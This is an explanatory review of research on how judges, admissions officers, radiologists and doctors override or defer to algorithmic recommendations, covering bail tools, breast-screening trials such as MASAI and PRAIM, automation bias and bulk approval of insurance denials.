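Overrides are much harder to evaluate in a court than in an experiment, where researchers usually know the right answer to every case. In court, researchers can see whether defendants commit misconduct on release only if the judge releases them, which is known as the selective labels problem. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of those released miss a hearing or get arrested again. A tool would also have released 80, including ten people whom the judge jailed. Nine of the 70 people whom both would release commit such misconduct, but nobody knows what the ten jailed people would have done. The tool's total could therefore be anything from nine to 19, so the judge may have done better or worse than the tool.

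Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, that judges also respond to things the records omit, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. The ten defendants therefore might not have behaved like released defendants with the same risk score, as an analyst could assume.

### Two ways round the missing outcomes

One solution uses the differences between judges. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang applied it to a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), since published in the *Review of Economic Studies*. Judges there worked rotating shifts, so among people arrested at similar times, chance largely determined who got which judge, and each judge faced much the same mix of defendants.

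If a judge had released everyone, that judge's cases would have shown how often all defendants commit misconduct, meaning that they miss a hearing or are arrested again. But judges' release rates ranged from just above 70 per cent to over 95. The researchers therefore plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. By extending the line to a release rate of 100 per cent, they estimated that 14.7 per cent of all defendants would have committed misconduct.

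They then repeated the calculation for defendants below various risk scores. This gave the misconduct rate the tool would have produced at any release rate, so they could compare each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. Matching the rates separates skill from leniency, because a judge who overrides the tool only to free more people may see more misconduct without being any worse at telling risky defendants from safe ones. The chance assignment of judges was essential, because without it the data were consistent with anywhere from none to 98 per cent of the judges doing worse than the tool.

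The other solution is to decide at random which cases come with the tool's advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses such a trial of the Public Safety Assessment, the bail tool described at the start, in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge chose between cash bail, which a defendant must deposit to go free, and a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

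Suppose 1,000 cases reach the judge with the advice and 1,000 without, and 700 people in each group would behave well on a signature bond. Nobody knows that the number is 700, but random allocation makes it about the same in both groups. If 600 well-behaved people get signature bonds without the advice and 620 get them with it, needless cash bails must have fallen from 100 to 80. If the true number were 750, they would have fallen from 150 to 130, still a drop of 20. The researchers can therefore measure how the advice changes the number of errors without knowing how many errors there are. For the tool deciding alone, they can only calculate a range for the difference, because no defendant in the trial had a decision from the tool alone.

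### Sixty-two judges and a local tool

The mid-Atlantic city had built its own tool and tested it on local defendants. The tool recommended detention for about 16 per cent of defendants, those with the highest score for a new arrest. In 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, judges overrode 18 per cent of all recommendations, including 12 per cent of those to release and 54 per cent of those to detain.

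Angelova and colleagues found that these overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent, compared with following the tool at the same release rates. They estimated that 90 per cent of the 62 judges did worse than the tool and 10 per cent did better. About 69 per cent of the judges did worse than a lottery that released the same share of defendants at random. Following the tool at the judges' existing release rates would have prevented roughly 300 incidents of misconduct a year.

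The comparison with the tool is more reliable than the comparison with a lottery. The 69 per cent figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 42 to 97, and the lottery's results depend on the accuracy of the line that the researchers extended to 100 per cent. But their averages suggest that judges were bad at choosing whom to jail. Judges released 83 per cent of defendants, and 15.9 per cent of those released committed misconduct. If 14.7 per cent of all defendants would have done so if released, then only about 9 per cent of the jailed defendants would have, a lower rate than among those the judges released. Given the margin of error, the jailed defendants may have been somewhat riskier than those released, but probably not by much.

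Even when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91 per cent of judges did worse than the tool. The weighting matters because some judges might have cared more about violence than about missed hearings, although the law told them to consider only missed hearings and new arrests. The differences between judges also reflect more than luck. When the researchers divided each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, results in one half predicted results in the other fairly well (a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise).

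A court could not easily have picked out the better judges in advance. They had about as many years of experience as the others and overrode the tool about as often, so a judge's override rate did not indicate how good the overrides were. The only clear difference in background was that former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. Estimates for individual judges were noisy, so the researchers put every judge with less than a 90 per cent chance of being worse than the tool in the better group. The group therefore probably included some judges who were no better than the tool. On average, though, its misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the tool's, while the other group's was 3.5 points above it.

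### What the better judges knew

Both groups of judges used the tool's inputs, such as age and past arrests, in almost the same way, but they differed in how they used the rest of the file. The weaker judges were harsher than the better ones on people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more lenient towards people who were charged with violence against an adult or whose file noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a witness, even though these facts did predict misconduct.

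When Angelova and colleagues surveyed 28 of the judges, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, and less to race. Irrelevant events also affected the weaker judges more. After another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges released 5.6 percentage points fewer people over the next four shifts, with no detectable fall in misconduct among those they released. The better judges' release rate hardly changed.

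The better judges may have been good at managing risk as well as predicting it. They were 12.8 percentage points more likely to order supervision and 9.3 points more likely to set conditions about drugs or alcohol, whereas the weaker judges more often set money bail. If supervision and treatment prevent misconduct, they account for part of the better judges' success, and a court that copied only those judges' choice of whom to release would get only part of the benefit.

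The review in the study was also unusually limited. Judges generally decided from a written report before they saw the defendant, the hearing lasted less than five minutes, and the prosecutor was almost never there. A judge who questions the defendant and hears both lawyers might have more useful information for correcting a tool, but also more irrelevant details to react to.

### One judge in Dane County

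Human judgement fared better in the Wisconsin trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in 30.1 per cent of cases when the judge had not seen the recommendation, and in 24.5 per cent when the judge had seen it. The advice therefore changed some decisions, but it made no significant difference to how often the judge was wrong, whether the researchers counted missed hearings, new arrests or new arrests for violence.

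The tool alone recommended cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, while the judge set it in about 25 per cent, and many of the extra bails would have been needless. The tool's overall error rate for violence was also significantly higher than the judge's. The researchers then gave the same facts to Llama 3, a language model that is now old, and it too would have set far more needless bails than the judge.

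Whether the judge or the tool is preferable depends on how one weighs the errors. For missed hearings, the judge was clearly better if a needless cash bail does at least 1.63 times as much harm as a missed hearing. For violence, the judge was clearly better if a needless bail does at least 0.35 times as much harm as a violent arrest. Many people would consider a violent arrest more than three times as bad as a needless bail, and at that weighting neither the judge nor the tool was clearly better. The tool was not clearly better at any weighting the researchers tried, from one-hundredth to 100.

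They also looked for a rule for when to show the judge the tool's advice. The best simple rule was to show it only for defendants with fairly high scores and a violence flag. Even this would have removed only about one error per 100 cases.

### How both findings can be right

The tool did better than most judges in one city but worse than the judge in Wisconsin, partly because the two comparisons used different thresholds for the tool. Suppose ten of 100 defendants would be arrested again if released without cash bail.

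| Who decides | Bails set | Future arrests missed | Needless bails | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 25 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Tool at its own threshold | 36 | 3 | 29 | 32 |
| Tool at the judge's rate | 25 | 4 | 19 | 23 |

The tool in this example ranks defendants better than the judge does, but its threshold is so strict that it makes more errors. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool at the threshold local officials had chosen, as in the middle row. Angelova and colleagues moved the threshold to match each judge's release rate, as in the last row, so their tool could not do worse than the judge just by being too harsh. A county with results like those in the table should change the threshold before deciding whether to trust the judge or the tool.

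The rarity of the outcome also affects error rates. Only about 5 per cent of the defendants in Dane County had a new arrest for violence. If roughly the same share would have had one on a signature bond, a court that never set cash bail would be wrong in 5 per cent of cases, while any rule that set it in 36 per cent of cases would be wrong in at least 31 per cent. When both errors count equally, the more lenient party will almost always have the lower error rate, however well or badly it identifies dangerous people.

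The city's tool was also built for its own defendants, while Dane County used one designed for courts across the country. The city study averaged over 62 judges, and the Wisconsin judge may have been as good as the best tenth of them. In the city study, missed hearings and new arrests counted as one outcome, while the Wisconsin researchers counted each outcome separately. The city study also compared release with jail, but in Wisconsin some people who got cash bail paid it and went home.

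The two studies answer different questions about advice. Every judge in the city saw the tool's recommendations, so nobody knows how those judges would have done without them. A court could find that its judges would do better if they followed the tool, but that showing it to them changes nothing because they override it too often or in the wrong cases.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review describes a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues in which judges released defendants with a 75 per cent predicted risk nearly as often as those with a 48 per cent risk. In simulations, replacing the judges with an algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent or jailing by up to 41.9 per cent. But when courts have introduced such tools and left the decisions to judges, the review finds at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and little sign that judges defer to the tools too much.

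### Whom the overrides favour

A tool recommends the same thing for everyone with the same score, and a reviewer then decides who gets an exception. Overrides can therefore widen or narrow the gap between racial groups.

A recommendation can matter a lot even when it adds no new information. Judges in Kentucky already had access to each defendant's risk level when, in June 2011, a new law began to recommend release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used about 131,000 cases to compare these defendants with high-risk ones, to whom the recommendation did not apply. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31 per cent.

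The law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which could explain part of the rise. Albright estimated that judges were already using them in about 80 per cent of cases before the law. After allowing for this, she concluded that the recommendation itself made release without money bail 30 to 40 per cent more common for defendants near the cut-off. She suggested that a judge who follows a recommendation expects less blame if the defendant commits misconduct, which fits the view of recommendations as defaults. Judges still required money bail from about half of the defendants whom the law recommended releasing without it. To override the recommendation, a judge only had to give a reason over the telephone, and "flight risk" was enough.

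In an earlier study of the same reform, Albright (2019) found that judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones (summarised in Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*). The overrides therefore increased racial disparities in detention.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied a tool that Virginia introduced to help judges keep low-risk offenders out of prison. According to Lee and colleagues, higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. They also report that judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores, and used the tool less over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that judges also departed from the tool's advice in favour of people who were married or had a job, and that Black defendants got longer sentences than the advice implied.

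Leniency towards the young may be justified, because a sentence is supposed to reflect guilt as well as risk. A judge may reasonably think that a 19-year-old is more likely to reoffend but less to blame. Longer sentences for Black defendants than for others with the same recommendation are much harder to justify, although the defendants may have differed in ways the data did not record. Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool. In the simulation, fewer people went to prison and slightly more reoffended. But Stevenson and Doleac assumed that imprisoned people would have reoffended as often as free people with the same score, and selective labels make that doubtful.

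The evidence from child protection is more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who take calls about possible abuse or neglect see a risk score and decide whether to screen the case in for further attention. Lee and colleagues report that Cheng and colleagues (2022) found the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent gap between the screen-in rates for Black and white children, which the workers' decisions reduced to 9 per cent.

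A smaller gap does not prove that decisions improved, since workers could close it by screening out children who need help or by screening in families who do not. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied the county's hotline and found that workers were less likely to follow the score when it misestimated the child's risk, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Review can help only if workers override wrong scores more often than sound ones, but this finding alone does not show that the difference was large enough to pass the break-even rule.

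Accuracy and fairness need not conflict. In the mid-Atlantic city, Angelova and colleagues compared release rates for white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. About a third of the judges had a smaller racial gap than the tool, and judges who were more accurate than the tool also tended to be fairer. A court that wants smaller gaps therefore has reason to study its most accurate judges before assuming that greater fairness would reduce safety.

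### A different score for the same applicant

Unlike courts, which can at least define a wrong release, universities have no agreed test for a wrong admission. Lee and colleagues therefore asked whether a machine's score affected admissions officers' decisions, rather than whether the officers were right to depart from it.

Two models can be equally accurate overall and still give the same person different scores, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. If decisions follow the score, an applicant's admission may depend on which model the university happened to buy or which years of data its engineers used.

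The experiment took place at a highly selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle, after many applicants had stopped submitting test scores. For each applicant, officers saw a score from 1 to 10 based on how likely the university was to admit them, given its past decisions. The researchers built two models by the same method, training one on a single year of applications and the other on two. The models were almost equally accurate but gave different scores to 73.2 per cent of the 19,545 applicants. Officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random for each applicant, and were not told which model it came from.

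Where the models disagreed, the university admitted about 4.4 per cent of applicants whose officers saw the higher score and 4.0 per cent of those whose officers saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance (interval −0.2 to 1.1). The researchers also found no reliable effect among applicants who got a 9 or 10 from at least one model and so had a more realistic chance of admission.

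"Barely changed" fairly describes the result for the university, but less so for an applicant. The experiment cannot rule out an effect of 1.1 percentage points, which would raise an applicant's chances by more than a quarter when only 4 per cent are admitted.

The results for larger disagreements are also uncertain. Lee and colleagues report no consistent pattern by the size of the gap between the two scores. However, where the first model gave the higher score, the signs of their estimates for each gap size do not match the admission rates printed beside them. By those rates, when the scores differed by two to six points, the university admitted about 4.2 per cent of applicants shown with the higher score and 3.1 per cent of those shown with the lower one. This is weak evidence, because the gap sizes were grouped after the fact and the effect ran strongly the other way at a gap of five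 points, but it is a reason to repeat the experiment with models that disagree more.

### Sound judgement or an ignored score

If the score had little effect, one explanation is that officers used it sensibly. They had essays, recommendation letters and knowledge of the university's priorities, which a score from 1 to 10 can't sum up. The university had also told them to treat the score as a rough guide to where to direct their attention, and no applicant was admitted or rejected automatically because of a score. An experienced officer might reasonably treat a 6 and a 7 as the same. On this view, human review worked as its defenders hope, by preventing an arbitrary choice between models from determining who was admitted.

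The other explanation is that officers hardly looked at the score. Applicants with higher displayed scores were more likely to get in, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that the scores were a meaningful input. But this would have happened even if the scores had been hidden, because the models were trained to predict the university's own decisions from much the same application forms. The researchers acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

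Whether admissions officers weigh a score or ignore it matters to anyone who wants to rely on such reviewers elsewhere. Officers who weigh it against other evidence might notice a strong applicant they had overlooked, and might reject the score when it is plainly wrong. If they ignore it, they avoid its errors but gain nothing from it, and the university could save the cost of the software. A court or hospital could also learn little from them about how its own staff would treat a score that they did read.

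The absence of a recommendation may also have kept the effect small. In Kentucky, a new recommendation changed decisions even though risk levels stayed the same. In the mid-Atlantic city, release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points where the tool's recommendation switched from release to detention. The admissions officers saw different scores but no recommendations. An institution worried about the arbitrary effects of choosing one model over another might therefore show scores without recommendations, though it would probably lose much of a good model's influence as well.

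A further trial could test whether officers are exercising sound judgement or neglecting the score by adding a group of applicants whose scores are hidden from them. Because the university meant the score only to guide attention, the trial should also record which applications officers open first and how long they spend on each. If hiding the score changed neither how officers read applications nor whom they admitted, they were probably ignoring it. If seeing the score led them to read high-scoring applications earlier or more closely, but they still admitted much the same people, the score was guiding attention as the university intended.

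## Overrides in medicine

Hospitals have tested machine advice in much larger randomised trials than courts have. The trials show that the effect of the advice depends heavily on what doctors see and when. A radiologist may see the machine's estimate from the start or get an alert only after calling a scan normal, while another doctor may read a diagnosis written by a language model.

### Reading a scan with the machine's estimate beside it

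In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists estimated the probability of disease from the chest X-rays of 324 past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's history, both or neither. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

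The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not significantly improve their average accuracy. Patient history, which the AI did not use, brought the radiologists' estimates 4 per cent closer to the specialists' opinion. This comparison may somewhat favour history because the specialists had read it too.

Seeing the AI's predictions reduced the average gap between those predictions and the radiologists' own estimates by 18 per cent. The radiologists' accuracy improved when the AI gave a high probability that a disease was absent but fell when its prediction was uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. This supports the earlier suggestion that a system should withhold scores near the cut-off.

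To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who combines evidence perfectly. Their model is

log odds after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds before)

A perfect reasoner would give the AI's evidence (b) and their own evidence (d) a weight of 1 each, and would count only what the AI's evidence adds to their own. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight (b was smaller than d). They also treated it as independent of their own, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

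Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and thinks disease is as likely as not. The AI's prediction, taken alone, would multiply the odds by four, but the radiologist gives it half weight (b = 0.5), which only doubles them. The radiologist's estimate therefore rises from 50 to 67 per cent. It should have stayed at 50 if the AI's prediction was based on the same shadow, and risen to 80 if it was based on separate evidence. Half weight is too much in the first case and too little in the second, so telling radiologists to trust the AI more, or less, would not solve the problem.

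Randomly assigned bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference either. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a hospital would do best to give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who cannot see its prediction. This calculation applies to radiologists who combine evidence as those in the study did. If training could correct their mistakes in combining evidence, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI.

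*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis (Sánchez, 2026), describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to put mammograms into standard categories, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Right category, right suggestion | Right category, wrong suggestion |
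|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI suggested the wrong category for a mammogram, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to get it right, but they still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The experiment probably doesn't show how often this happens in a clinic, because its AI was wrong in 30 per cent of cases, which no real AI would be, and no patient's health was at stake.

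Experience gave readers more protection against AI errors in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. False AI marks on brain scans cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63 to 23 per cent, but the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63 per cent. Each figure comes from only 30 readings. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, misleading advice nearly halved new radiology trainees' accuracy on malignant cases, but advanced trainees' accuracy held steady. A hospital that uses AI to make up for junior doctors' inexperience is therefore relying on the doctors least able to catch the AI's errors.

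An AI can also mislead doctors when it marks nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71 per cent without the AI and 39 per cent with it.

### Letting the machine decide who needs two readers

Many breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read every scan to guard against missed cancers. A Swedish trial called MASAI tested whether an AI system could decide which scans needed two readers. The system scored each scan from 1 to 10. Scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest went to one. The radiologists could see the score and, on scans that scored 8 or higher, marks on suspicious areas.

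The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading. The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the final follow-up from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

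| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Later cancers that screening had missed, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

With AI, radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, with almost no increase in needless recalls. The last row shows cancers that came to light before the next screening or within two years of a woman's final one. Their rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial ruled out an increase of 20 per cent or more, the limit the researchers had set in advance, but it doesn't establish that AI reduced these cancers.

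The rates in the last row correspond to about 82 missed cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference of only 11. If the 76 extra cancers found at screening had all been about to cause symptoms, the difference should have been much larger. Many would probably have been found at a later screening, or never. Gommers and colleagues report that screening found 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without, but a cancer found at screening raises this figure even if it would never have harmed the woman.

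MASAI is strong evidence that AI can direct radiologists to the scans where they are most useful. It cannot show how much the radiologists improved on the AI's readings, because no group of women had their scans read by the AI alone.

### An alert after the doctor says "normal"

PRAIM, a German study of breast screening, reverses the usual veto by having software challenge the radiologist's decision. The radiologist first reads the scan without any marks from the AI. If the radiologist calls it normal but the software rates it highly suspicious, an alert marks the suspicious area. The radiologist must then look again and either change the assessment or reject the alert.

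The software cannot order a recall, so a human still makes the final decision. But the alert can prevent missed cancers, which a human veto over recalls cannot do. The alert should also cause less anchoring than a mark that is visible from the start, because the radiologist has already formed an opinion when it appears. The software does give one kind of advice earlier, by tagging more than half of all scans as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist.

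*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 sites. At least one of the two radiologists used the AI software for 260,739 of them. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with it and 38.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

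PRAIM, the German study, was not randomised, and some radiologists used the software for scans tagged "normal" but switched to another program for the rest. Before adjustment, the recall rate was 44.5 per 1,000 with the software and 38.4 without it, and the gain in cancers detected was only 0.4 per 1,000. The Swedish trial makes a real gain in detection more believable, but PRAIM's finding on recalls depends heavily on the adjustment.

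The records of individual alerts are more informative about overrides. The software showed an alert for 2,233 scans, and radiologists changed their assessment of 1,077 of them. Of these women, 541 were recalled and 204 had cancer. That is about 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women screened, so the alerts could account for most of the adjusted gain. Eisemann and colleagues conclude that these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, but the second radiologist might have flagged some of them.

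Radiologists also overrode the software by treating scans it had tagged "normal" as suspicious. These overrides led to 1,905 recalls and found 20 cancers, or one for every 95 recalls, compared with one for every two or three recalls after accepted alerts. A programme that let the software clear these scans alone would have missed the 20 cancers but spared 1,885 healthy women a recall. When Eisemann and colleagues simulated this policy, the adjusted detection rate was still 16.7 per cent higher than without AI, and the recall rate was 15 per cent lower.

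Because of the selective labels problem, nobody yet knows whether radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues leave that question to a follow-up of two to three years, which should also help to show how many of the extra cancers mattered. About 60% of the extra cancers, which amounted to one per 1,000 women, were an early, non-invasive type that may never become dangerous, and the increase in invasive cancers could be due to chance.

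### Doctors who veto the machine's recalls

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) shows how an ordinary veto affects the same kind of advice. The British study took past scans from 45,602 women and replaced the second human reader with an AI. At one centre, pairs of human readers settled disagreements between the AI and the first reader, while at the other they reviewed every proposed recall. The study used more than three years of records to identify which women later developed cancer.

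Before this review, the AI or the first reader had flagged about a third of the cancers that originally came to light only after the screening. After the review, fewer than a tenth were still flagged. The reviewers overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI, including 80 for cancers that the original screening had also missed.

But the reviewers also removed many false alarms, cutting the share of healthy women facing a recall from 11.8 to 3.2 per cent. This spared roughly 3,900 healthy women a recall, while about 117 women with cancer lost theirs, a ratio of about 33 to one. After review, about four healthy women were recalled for each woman with cancer, so the reviewers were not unusually reckless by the programme's own standards.

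The reviewers also had good reason to doubt many of the AI's correct recalls. Among the 84 overruled cases in which experts had recorded the cancer's position, the AI marked the wrong place in 36, and it marked the cancer and nothing else in only 24. A reviewer who finds healthy tissue in the marked area will sensibly reject the recall, even if there is cancer elsewhere in the breast.

After review, the AI and one human reader did about as well as two human readers. The arrangement nearly halved the number of ordinary readings but required 53 per cent more reviews. In such a system, a more accurate AI might not find many more cancers early unless it can also show reviewers where to look.

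### Diagnoses in prose

A radiologist can check a marked area by looking at it. Sánchez suggests that a written diagnosis is harder to check, because checking it takes much the same reasoning as making a diagnosis independently. That might explain the results of a trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 doctors worked on complex written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

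Later trials have had better results from combining doctors with AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which the AI gave either the first or the second opinion. Doctors did better under both arrangements than with conventional resources, but neither arrangement proved better than the AI alone.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 101 American doctors on questions that general doctors had sent to specialists. Each doctor wrote treatment plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Access to AI improved the plans, but the assisted doctors still scored below leading models working alone. Some didn't use the AI, and those who did averaged fewer than two exchanges with it.

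The doctors often left out the AI's valuable suggestions. Wu and colleagues calculate that plans including them would have been better than both the doctors' own plans and the AI's. The calculation relies on hindsight because it adds only the suggestions that specialists judged appropriate, which a doctor would have to pick out from the bad ones.

A doctor who only deletes an AI system's bad suggestions would miss most of the severe errors. Across the systems that Wu and colleagues tested, over 80 per cent of severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test.

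In at least one randomised trial, described by Sánchez, researchers planted errors in a language model's advice. All 44 doctors in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Some received the model's ordinary suggestions, and others received suggestions with serious errors in three of six cases. The doctors given the errors reasoned less accurately, so the course did not fully protect them. It may still have helped, but the trial could not test this because it had no untrained doctors for comparison.

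References can make a wrong answer more convincing. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a non-randomised study in which 46 doctors answered questions about skin disease before and after seeing a language model's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. The table shows what the doctors did when they disagreed with the model and either they or the model was right.

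| Situation | No source seemed to support the model | At least one source did |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, doctor wrong: doctor switched to the right answer | 34% | 77% |
| Model wrong, doctor right: doctor kept the right answer | 92% | 35% |

Trusting supported answers made sense on average, since the model was right on 93 per cent of questions where most doctors thought a source supported its answer, and on 66 per cent of the others. But this trust left doctors with little protection when a wrong answer came with a convincing source. The lower row is based on only 48 decisions, and the doctors judged the sources themselves, so those who already found an answer plausible may have judged its sources more generously.

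Most of this research uses written cases, which leave doctors time to think. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised test of AI suggestions that arrived while doctors were still questioning a simulated patient. The researchers again found a sign of over-reliance.

### When doctors dismiss most warnings

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions. Many warnings don't matter for the patient concerned, and doctors who see them all day learn to dismiss them, a habit called alert fatigue. A high dismissal rate may simply reflect how many of the warnings are useless, so it doesn't prove that doctors are careless.

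The Epic Sepsis Model alerts hospital staff to possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it before anyone had independently evaluated it. Sánchez reports that in a later test on 38,455 hospital stays, only 12 per cent of its alerts were right. Of 1,000 such alerts, 120 would be real. A doctor who judged every alert correctly would dismiss the other 880, but a doctor who dismissed 880 at random would act on only about 14 of the real ones. Both have the same dismissal rate, so a hospital has to measure separately how often its staff dismiss real alerts and false ones. The model also gave no alert for two-thirds of sepsis cases, so even a doctor who judged every alert correctly could not make it safe.

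Alerts can be useful even when their success rate is low. In PRAIM, about one in 11 alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, yet radiologists acted on nearly half of them. The alerts appeared in fewer than 1 per cent of examinations and marked a specific spot, so they were relatively easy to check. A hospital could apply this to drug warnings by interrupting doctors only for the most dangerous combinations and stating which fact in the patient's record triggered the warning.

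### Whether doctors lose the skill to overrule

A doctor who cannot find a tumour unaided is unlikely to notice when an AI misses it. Suppose doctors find 80 per cent of the tumours that an AI misses. If their skill declined by a fifth, they would find only 64 per cent, but the AI's own accuracy figures would stay the same.

The best-known evidence of such a decline comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In one randomised trial that Sánchez describes, doctors using AI found adenomas in 54.8 per cent of patients, compared with 40.4 per cent for doctors working without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who have become used to AI perform without it.

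Researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. The drop of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences.

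*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises critics' serious objections to the study. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect how many adenomas doctors find. The study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they do much of the searching. Neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, although both might be expected to fall if doctors had lost skill.

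Sánchez searched four medical databases in July and August 2026 and found no other study that measured this kind of skill loss directly. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2014 study of pilots that gives some reason for concern. In it, Casner and colleagues found that automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next.

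Doctors get more practice when they judge each case before seeing the machine's answer, as in PRAIM's alerts and the hybrid confirmation tree, but nobody has shown that this preserves their skill. A hospital could check for skill loss by having doctors work some sessions without AI and tracking what they find. To separate skill loss from changes in patients, researchers would need to randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then test both groups without it.

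## Approval in bulk and under time pressure

A reviewer with 400 cases to decide in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, including the time to open the record. If a proper check takes six minutes, the reviewer can examine 80 cases and must sign the other 320 unread. Suppose 20 of the 400 recommendations are wrong, and a proper check would catch half of them. With time to check every case, the reviewer would catch ten errors, but in an eight-hour day they would catch about two.

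More generally, if N cases arrive, each needs t minutes and the reviewer has T minutes, the catch rate falls from C to

C × T/(N × t)

once the work exceeds the time available. The false override rate falls in the same proportion, so the results approach those of the machine alone. The reviewer's formal power doesn't change, since they may still reject any of the 400. Examining them all would take five reviewers.

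### Insurance denials signed in batches

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how the American health insurer Cigna denies some claims. A system called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", compares the test a patient had with the diagnosis on the claim and flags pairs that Cigna does not accept. A company doctor then signs the denials. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor described signing 50 denials in ten seconds.

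One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year, which at 1.2 seconds each is about 40 hours of work. If the doctor had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, each claim would have had less than ten seconds. Giving each claim six minutes would have taken about 38 doctors working those same hours. On these figures, signing denials filled only a small part of the doctor's working time, so the process was evidently never meant to include a longer review.

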